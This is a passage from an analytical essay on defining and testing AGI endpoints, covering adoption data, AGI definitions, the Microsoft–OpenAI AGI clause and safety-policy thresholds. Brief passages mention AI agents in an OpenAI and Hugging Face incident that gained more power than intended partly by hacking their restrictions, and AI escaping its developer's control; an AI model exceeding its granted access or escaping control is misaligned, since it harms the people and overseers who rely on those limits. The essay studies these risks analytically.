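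Large economic effects may also come long after both endpoints. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, up from 2.5% in their ordinary forecast. They pointed to slow adoption, scarce energy and chips, and an aging population as limits on growth. They were unsure, with a range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050, but even 7% is below the 10% that some people use as a mark of AGI.

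The evidence from late 2026 slightly favors AI research being automated first. Research at Anthropic has sped up, while the best agent in July completed only 16% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. But much of the progress has been in coding, which is both a large part of AI research and one of the most common remote jobs, so it is consistent with either order. Jobs such as accounting and customer support would be a better test. If AI took over most of that work while AI companies still needed people to choose their experiments, Erdil and Barnett would be right about the order, even if they had underestimated how much AI could speed up research.

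## Does reaching an endpoint change anything by itself?

Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey typically expected little extra growth even from very capable AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have a general argument for such modest expectations. They made it in May 2025 in "AGI is not a milestone", an essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had just released a model called o3, which some well-known commentators considered a kind of AGI and others considered a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it made no practical difference who was right. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

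1. AI changes the economy only when people use it widely. That takes new products, trained workers, reorganized companies and new laws, and with earlier technologies of this kind it took decades.
2. No sharp change in what AI systems can do marks the point at which they become AGI.
3. A system's abilities don't determine its power, because people decide what it may act on.
4. So on the day a company releases a system, nobody can tell whether it will transform the world.
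5. A declaration that AGI exists therefore gives businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important, but they reject the idea that the transformation starts on a particular date. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is Karnofsky's rough definition. In July 2026 he also said that AI will do any task people can specify precisely, in an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*.

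Their conclusion depends on both slow effects and the absence of a sharp threshold. Slow effects alone wouldn't support it. A factory owner who learned in 1890 that electric motors worked had good reason to start planning, even though the gains were decades away. But if abilities rise gradually, people learn little from an announcement of AGI that they couldn't have learned the month before.

But a gradual rise in ability can have a sudden effect. By Amdahl's law, AI that does 99% of a research project can make it at most 100 times as fast, but that limit disappears when AI takes over the last 1%. An endpoint that requires AI to do *all* of some kind of work, such as PASTA, may therefore mark a real change, while one that requires AI to do most of it probably doesn't.

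Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this. In September 2025, in the same newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, they described plans for a warning system that would detect when AI agents cross thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They call such thresholds necessary but not always sufficient. They therefore object more to a single threshold for everything than to endpoints as such.

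### Nuclear weapons, electricity and steam

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI lacks two properties of the atomic bomb, which many people compare it to. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and it changed world politics at once.

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 supports them on the first point, since people who had all seen the same model disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. The U.S. Census Bureau has also changed its term for AI, though the software that businesses use is the same as before. The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked in its business survey since October 19 about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

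For economic effects, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet, which all took decades to spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates the invention of AI methods from product development, adoption and the wider changes that follow, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. The Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because that growth lasted for decades. It would not have met the standard of 10% growth that some people use for AGI. They add that steam power alone could not have caused it, because the Romans knew about steam power and did not industrialize.

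These comparisons show that slow change is common, though software reaches people much faster than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people with access to software don't necessarily use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. That fits the claim that products matter as well as abilities, but it fits less well with the claim that adoption has to wait for people to change their habits, because one design decision was enough to increase use.

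### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. They find both in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, which researchers can test on the system alone. Ordering materials and directing experiments are powers, which an AI has only if somebody gives it an account, a budget and permission. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes. They expect companies to do so because unsupervised AI is bad for business, and they want regulators to add pressure where necessary.

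Distinguishing capability from power makes definitions easier to read, but in practice the two are connected. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had more power than anyone had meant to give them, and they gained it partly by being good at hacking. The better an AI is at finding gaps in its restrictions, the harder it is to limit its power.

Their view of business incentives is also open to dispute. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, agree that the exact threshold of human parity is "economically and philosophically moot". But they argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. A company can then gain by using unchecked work while other people bear part of the risk. If they are right, competition pushes companies toward giving AI more power.

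### What businesses did with AI in 2026

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from a quarter to nine tenths because they count different things. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That was slightly more than businesses had predicted. Between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among businesses with at least 250 employees, Willison's chart shows a rise from about 30% in February to about 40% in October.

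Other sources give much higher figures. Among the businesses whose payments the finance company Ramp tracks, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations used AI regularly. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that neither figure covers all businesses. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

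Workers use AI more than the Census figures suggest. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, when the Census figure for businesses using any AI was about 18%. Part of the gap exists because the Census figure gives every business equal weight, regardless of size. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), finds that weighting businesses by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%. Some employees also use AI at businesses that haven't formally adopted it.

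Most of this use is shallow. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarizes Census answers in which the most common use of generative AI was writing or editing documents and email. In the same answers, 64% of adopters had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old building.

Effects on employment were correspondingly small. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses using AI said it had not changed their total employment in the past six months. The rest split almost evenly between growth and cuts, and the answers had been similar two years earlier. AI had taken over some of an employee's tasks at only about one American business in 50. Among those businesses, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1%, which is roughly one in 700 of all American businesses.

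The employment data end in February, before the year's most capable models came out. "The Microstructure of AI Diffusion" also finds that businesses that use AI in more functions and invest more in fitting it into their operations are more likely to report job cuts. This is only a correlation, but if deeper use does cause job cuts, the average effect is small because most use is shallow, and it will grow as use deepens.

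Productivity figures don't show a clear break either. According to the revised estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average, and AI can't explain all of the improvement because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth in the third quarter alone was much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, but that figure is weak evidence about AI because the first estimate, reported a month earlier in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was only 3.6%.

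The effect is hard to see because people use AI for a small share of their working hours. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites estimates that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that this raised labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, as it would be if AI saved a quarter of the time on the work people used it for. If better models saved half the time instead, the highest estimate would rise from 0.875% to 1.75%. If people used the old models for ten times as many hours, it would rise to 8.75%. At this stage, using AI for more hours would raise productivity much more than improving the models, although better models also attract more use.

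### Slow adoption or missing ability?

The 2026 data show a lag between what AI can do and its effects on the economy, but don't show what causes it. Businesses may be slow to use what AI can already do, or AI may still be unable to do what they need. Dwarkesh Patel argues for the second explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities".

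Patel says that if AI models were like people on a server, companies would take them on more easily than they hire people. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Hiring a stranger is risky, but an employer could start another copy of an AI that had already proved itself. Patel also borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, without anyone redesigning it for them. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel would expect companies to spend trillions on AI that could do their work, but they spend far less.

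This is a good reply to the comparison with electricity, because offices already suit workers who take instructions, ask questions and learn. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents could replace workers without careful evaluation and changes to how work is done. But the adoption data come from AI that isn't a drop-in worker, so they can't show how fast one would spread.

Still, immigrants have advantages that an AI would lack. An employer can fire or sue an accountant who lies, and courts know how to handle the case. Even a skilled immigrant may wait years for a license to practice medicine, and no licensing board has a procedure for software. People would also have to check the AI's work. A lawyer who needs half an hour to check a contract can approve 16 in an eight-hour day, no matter how many the AI drafts. Catalini and colleagues think this capacity for checking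 limits the value people get from AI. An AI with a long record of good work might need less checking, as a trusted employee does, but building that record would take time.

For now, both explanations predict small economic effects. If an AI passed a hiring trial like Benjamin Mann's, Patel would expect rapid adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect it to take decades. Licensing, liability and checking make decades plausible in medicine or law, but it is hard to see why a software company would wait that long. Until such an AI exists, the objection is right about economic effects. Announcements of AGI in 2026 gave most employers no reason to change their plans.

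### Should an endpoint count ability or use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world rather than a system, because whether AI outperforms people at most jobs depends partly on what people let it do. For example, society won't let AI conduct large medical experiments on people, so no AI can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. They call it a "category error" to test for AGI in this sense in a laboratory.

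Human researchers also need permission for their experiments, so the example is weaker than it seems. A realistic test also doesn't require a whole society to adopt AI. Mann's trial needs only one willing employer for each job, so it could show that AI can do real work years before most employers use it.

The date of even a modest endpoint can shift by years depending on whether AI only has to be able to do the task or people have to be using it to do so. For example, suppose the endpoint is AI that can write and edit routine business documents as well as an office worker, and GPT-4 was the first model that could.

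| What counts as arrival | Date |
|---|---|
| A model can do the work | March 2023 |
| Half of the businesses in Ramp's data pay for AI | By September 2026 |
| Half of American workers use generative AI for work | About April 2027 |
| Half of American businesses use AI | About late 2029 |

The last two dates come from extending recent trends in a straight line. The share of workers rose from 33% to 41% in the 15 months to November 2025, and the share of businesses rose 7.3 percentage points in just under 11 months. Adoption often speeds up in the middle, so both dates may be too late. But both shares include any use of AI, even at a business where one manager occasionally uses it to edit an email. An endpoint that required AI to do half of all business writing would probably come later.

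An AI's ability can also be unrelated to how widely it is used. If every business used a mediocre AI for email, a use-based endpoint could be reached without much changing, while a powerful AI that its developer kept for itself would never reach one. An endpoint based on ability avoids both problems but doesn't measure effects on jobs or output.

Ajeya Cotra prefers a milestone that depends on both what AI can do and how it is used. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a population of AI systems that could maintain and reproduce itself without people, which would require AI to be running power plants and chip factories already. She calls the dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" because she expects use to follow ability quickly in the AI industry, and anyone who expects a longer delay has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. The drawback is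 that a late forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster doubts the ability or the use. Forecasters could avoid this by giving a date for each.

### Automated research needs only one user

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after AI can do the work. The industry is lightly regulated and its staff like new technology. AI companies are already automating as much of their research as they can, and they could take over parts of the supply chain that lag behind. She also expects earlier AI to be doing much of the work by then, so switching to a better model would be quick.

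Anthropic's experience supports her estimate for code. Claude went from writing very little of the company's code to writing most of it in little more than a year, while only a quarter of American businesses used AI at all by the autumn of 2026. The estimate is less secure for chip factories and power plants, which take years to build even with excellent designs.

For AI research, this makes the comparison with electricity much less relevant. An AI that improves AI needs only one user, the company that built it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement between "AI as Normal Technology" and the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* to this point. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on a long exchange between researchers and users, so slow adoption would also slow the technology down.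 They argue that some abilities may require real-world data that are slow to collect. That seems likely for medicine or management, but less likely for coding and mathematics, where a computer in the laboratory can check the results.

Some dangers also require only one user. An AI that escaped its developer's control, or helped a small group attack a power grid, could do great harm before most businesses had adopted similar AI. Slow adoption might even increase the damage, because better protection would take longer to reach everyone and an attacker needs only one weak target.

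Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In a May 2025 essay, they accept that AI which keeps improving itself might have some sudden effects even if wide adoption stayed slow, and they call for early warning systems. That September they wrote that their framework would hold even for self-improving AI, but admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement caused a break with the past. He still believes that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may be right about jobs, but METR estimates that one company, Anthropic, is already improving its models about twice as fast as before.

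They also observe that AI could count as AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI. This is a good reason not to use AGI as the warning sign, but it doesn't apply to endpoints that describe automated research directly, such as the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher. If a company credibly announced that it no longer needed human researchers, a supermarket chain could carry on as before, but a government would have reason to ask that same week who controlled the system, how well the company had secured it and how soon the next one would be ready.

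## Can these endpoints be made precise enough to test or enforce?

Before acting on an announcement of automated research, a government would need a way to check it. Checking most endpoints requires judgment, because their definitions use wording such as "most" or "as well as a skilled person". Researchers have proposed more formal definitions of advanced AI. Companies and legislators have written functional definitions into contracts, safety policies and laws, so someone eventually has to decide whether AI has met them.

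### Performance and breadth

The best-known scheme is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which grades an AI system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). A general system is "Emerging" if it is as good as an unskilled person at most cognitive tasks, or somewhat better. It is "Competent" if it reaches at least the median of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. Skilled adults are people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English.

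In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. The chatbots could write short essays and simple code at a Competent level but were weaker at most other things. Morris and colleagues considered Competent the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI.

Under the scheme, a system qualifies by showing that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. It must also be able to learn new skills and request help when it needs it, abilities that most remote-work benchmarks don't test. The scheme uses a separate scale, from tool to independent agent, for how much freedom people give the AI, because a company may choose to use an Expert system only as a tool.

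Morris and colleagues don't define their levels by economic effects, though they expect that Competent AI may bring rapid social change and that Expert AI will displace workers in more and more industries. They match the OpenAI charter's "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" to the Exceptional level, but someone else could read the same words as beating the median worker, which requires only the Competent level. The difference between those readings could account for much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

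The scheme also does not specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must pass. Each level's definition refers to "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues expect a test's pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and a model matches the median skilled adult on 850. The model is Competent if the pass mark is a simple majority, but still Emerging if the pass mark is 90%.

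They decided not to propose a test because they thought a wider range of people needed to be involved in choosing the tasks. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, which would make it harder for developers to train for the test. Having judges choose the jobs, as in Andrew Ng's test, would also make this harder. But with a living benchmark, models that passed in 2026 and 2028 would have passed different tests.

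### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) answers both open questions. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from about a century of results on human mental tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI.

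GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Most of the increase came from reasoning (from 0 to 7 points), mathematics (from 4 to 10) and hearing (from 0 to 6). Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without a reminder. This fits Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that language models don't improve at a job the way a human assistant would.

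Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. In mathematics, for example, a model gets full marks for knowing what a well-educated adult knows. GPT-5 had full marks in 2025, so gaining the ability to help prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later would not have raised its total.

The equal weights are another reason. Hearing, which includes a sense of rhythm, counts as much as reasoning, though an accountant needs reasoning far more. If memory storage were worth 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. A model with full marks in everything except memory storage, where it scored zero, might be unable to do any job that people learn by practice, yet under equal weights it would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI.

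Tests designed for people may also measure something different in a machine. A person who can retell a story a week later can probably remember what a client said last week, because both tasks use the same memory. An AI might pass the story test by searching its saved notes and still fail to detect that a new request conflicts with an old one.

### Speed of learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that the field should stop aiming for generality. They say that people aren't general either, because evolution made them good at what they needed to survive, and that people can't see how much else they are bad at. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write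 a program that beats him easily.

Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They argue that testing AI against the charter's definition would require an ever-growing list of tasks, whereas learning speed gives researchers a single quantity to improve.

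Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case against generality on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but nearly all of the rest are problems nobody wants solved, so this limit is weak evidence about whether one system could do everything an employer would pay for. They also predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at each than a specialist. But in 2026 Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and also wrote most of Anthropic's code, so specialization doesn't seem to be necessary for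 very strong results in a field.

SAI is also harder to measure than it looks. "Any task humans can do" covers as long a list of tasks as the charter does, and somebody has to choose which new skills to time. Learning speed can also be measured in several ways, including by time and by number of examples. Suppose one system learns a firm's tax work in an hour from 10,000 past cases, while another takes a week but needs only 20. The first takes less time, but a small firm with 20 past cases can use only the second.

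Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how fast an AI must learn to meet their definition. They also don't define "utility", though they suggest that it might mean economic value or whatever society agrees on. The definition therefore doesn't specify an economic effect, although an AI that could learn any job quickly and cheaply would be closer to a drop-in worker than one that scored well on a fixed list of tasks.

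### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several definitions to judge the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim himself as a typical version of an argument common between 2023 and 2025, and he used evidence from 2024 and 2025.

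| What the definition counts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if people accept the tasks as broad enough |
| Ability to do most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Place in the Levels of AGI | "Emerging", so not yet AGI in the usual sense |
| Match with a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Fails, notably on long-term memory |
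| Efficiency at learning new kinds of puzzle | Fails, with a best competition score of 24% |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible or desirable | No verdict |

The claim and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition both use the phrase "well-educated adult". The claim is that AI beats such a person at *many* things, while the definition, which the AI fails to meet, requires it to match them at everything on the list. People who say AI is "smarter than a college graduate" often don't say which they mean.

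Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same verdicts. The verdicts also concern different systems, since Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, and the puzzle score comes from an entry in a 2025 competition. However, the pattern is much the same for GPT-5 alone. It matched a well-educated adult in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scored only 57% overall on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. It also did not match experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

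The undecided verdict on economic value was reasonable for 2025. By late 2026, the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work had provided more evidence, which suggested that AI had not yet reached the endpoint for remote work.

Aguilera Briones also grades the definitions on whether they are testable, broad, clear about autonomy, clear about whom they compare AI with, and stable over time. The ten abilities and the puzzle test score highest, with three high grades and two partial ones each. The charter's definition gets "partial" on all five. So the definitions that are easiest to apply have the least to do with the economy. He grades them on the assumption that their purpose is to settle publicly whether AGI has arrived. A definition meant to trigger safety measures could reasonably be less strict, since a false alarm may do less harm than a missed danger.

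He adds that people should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who delivers it and who may change the rule. Those questions matter much more when money depends on the verdict, as it did for Microsoft and OpenAI, than they do in a seminar.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract, which became public as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. VentureBeat reported that any system the board judged to be AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms.

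This meant that a lot of money depended on a vague phrase. By October 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. Musk made the opposite complaint in court, claiming that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). The charter's wording alone could not have settled either dispute.

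A later agreement, from 2023, added a numerical threshold. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI was far from that threshold, since it was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

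The profit test is a poor measure of AI. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, while a system that did all of its research in secret might earn nothing directly. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the early investors everything it owed them. It was also less exact than it appears, because it depended on the *ability* to generate $100 billion rather than on having generated it. Somebody would have had to forecast OpenAI's sales and costs and decide how many years of profits to include.

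In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 with or without AGI, but would be exclusive only until AGI.

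The panel prevented the company that gained from a declaration from making it alone. But the companies published no definition, criteria or list of members, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Independent experts disagree about AGI as much as everyone else does, so the choice of members might have decided the result. Where the agreement needed a measurable quantity, it used computing power. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would have to stay within set computing limits.

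Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in February 2026, in a joint statement that Microsoft published, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they removed most of the provisions that depended on that definition and process. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The definition may still have some minor role, since the announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods. The companies haven't explained why they made the change.

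Over seven years, two companies with excellent lawyers and better information than anyone else tried the charter's wording, a profit figure and a panel, and ended up with dates, a percentage and a cap. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that a contractual threshold may reward delay, vagueness and shifting definitions. In this case, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. By September 2026, payments no longer depended on the word, so Greg Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without risking the start of a formal process worth billions of dollars.

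### Thresholds in safety policies

Replacing AGI with a date worked because only money was at stake. It would not work for a safety rule, since the danger depends on what AI can do, whatever the year. AI companies therefore still use functional thresholds in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which abilities call for stronger protections. The thresholds for AI research compare a model with human researchers or with past rates of progress. In the versions that the three leading companies published in 2025, they amounted to this:

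| Company | Compared with researchers | Compared with past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely | Two years of progress at the average pace of 2018–2024 happen in one year |
| OpenAI | The AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | An improvement as large as a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
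| Google DeepMind | The AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI development speeds up substantially compared with historical rates, because of AI |

OpenAI's framework also had a threshold for a superhuman research scientist, which would count as equivalent to the fivefold acceleration.

These thresholds are much closer to the dangers that worry the companies than a score for ten mental abilities, but they are hard to apply. OpenAI can't rerun 2024 with an extra engineer for each of its researchers, so it has to imagine the comparison. An "entry-level researcher" may do different work every year, especially at a company where AI keeps taking over the easier tasks. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially".

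Anthropic's measure of past progress looks the most exact. It uses effective training compute, which combines the computing power that goes into training a model with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a thousandfold (35² is 1,225). Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the question of whether the pace has doubled remains important. METR's assessment in October 2026 put the company's recent pace at 1.9 times its earlier one, almost exactly on the line. An auditor who had METR's figures and the 2025 threshold would still have to decide:

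- **What to measure.** METR used an index of benchmark results, while the threshold refers to effective compute. The two need not rise together.
- **Which past to compare with.** METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already 10% faster than the 2018–2024 average, 1.9 becomes 2.1 and Anthropic is over the line.
- **Whether the cause matters.** METR's tentative guess about AI's share of the acceleration implies that AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7.
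- **Whose progress counts.** The threshold refers to the most capable model in the world. Including other companies' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4.
- **How long the faster pace must last.** A year of observations gives the best evidence, but by then the faster progress has already happened. A projection gives earlier warning and is easier to dispute.
- **How sure to be.** METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit both a pace well short of double and one far beyond it.
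- **What evidence to accept.** Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, so a second auditor without the same access couldn't check the first one's work.

An auditor could use these choices to reach a preferred answer without misreporting any numbers. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest, because each choice has a reasonable defense. An outside auditor is therefore of limited help if the company still writes the threshold and can change it.

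### Functional wording in law

Legislators have the same difficulty, and they usually respond by adding a number that is easier to check. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. That is a functional definition, though a much lower bar than AGI. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The main test for systemic risk is also functional, based on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

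No regulator could easily test every model against that standard, so the Act presumes that a model meets it if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk even above this threshold, and the European Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below it, so the threshold determines which of them has to make the case.

Computing power is a convenient measure because companies can count it before a model is finished, but its relation to ability keeps changing. If a developer makes training ten times as efficient, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^25 operations needs only 2 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold, even though it is just as capable. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models every year unless somebody lowers it. If the test is instead a comparison with "the most advanced models",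 a model can stop qualifying as the best models improve, even though it is no less dangerous.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to the endpoints that forecasters use. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, which it defines by a training threshold of 10^26 operations. It also defines artificial superintelligence as a system that could work on broad goals for long periods without supervision, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control. "Most domains or tasks" is no more exact than the charter's "most economically valuable work", and a court would have to interpret it if a company's right to release a model depended on it.

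Another problem is that countries without leading AI companies mostly adopt thresholds other people wrote. Aguilera Briones notes that the 19 countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.1% of the world's AI investment but produce 6.6% of its economic output. He argues that every country needs enough expertise to challenge a foreign definition of AGI and refuse changes to it, though he doesn't think every country needs its own definition. He says this expertise would cost far less than building models. He discloses, as his method requires, that he would benefit professionally if governments adopted his approach.

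### Exact tests and relevant ones

It is hard to make a test both exact and relevant. To make a test exact, its designers must settle every choice in advance, including the tasks, the pass mark and the comparison. But nobody knows yet which tasks will matter most for an AI that doesn't exist, so an exact test will probably leave out something important. Chess as a test of machine intelligence and a profit threshold of $100 billion are both exact in this way. Looser wording, such as "dramatically faster progress", stays relevant because it leaves those choices until later, but the people who make them will then know what they stand to gain.

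One way to handle this is to use exact tests to trigger an investigation and leave the decision to the investigators' judgment. The EU's threshold works roughly like this. Such a test can be crude as long as it triggers too early more often than too late, and investigators can consider evidence that nobody thought to put in the rule. But false alarms take time and money, and a regulator that gets many may stop taking them seriously.

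A rule can also state in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company must add protections once its pace of progress has doubled. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 would not trigger the rule if it applies only when the evidence *shows* a doubling, but would trigger it if the rule applies unless the evidence *rules out* a doubling. The first version may be fairer for a contract between two companies, but there is a good case for the second when a system might be improving itself faster than anyone can check, since waiting for certainty could mean acting too late.

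The judge's incentives also matter. OpenAI's board and Microsoft each had a financial interest in a particular answer about AGI. An employer in Benjamin Mann's hiring trial has an interest in getting the answer right, because a bad hire costs money. The trial is slow, but it has an exact result, hired or not hired, and it tests the work that forecasters care about. AI research has no comparable judge, because the only employers who could run the trial are the companies that build the AI.

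## Do vivid descriptions of AI help or mislead?

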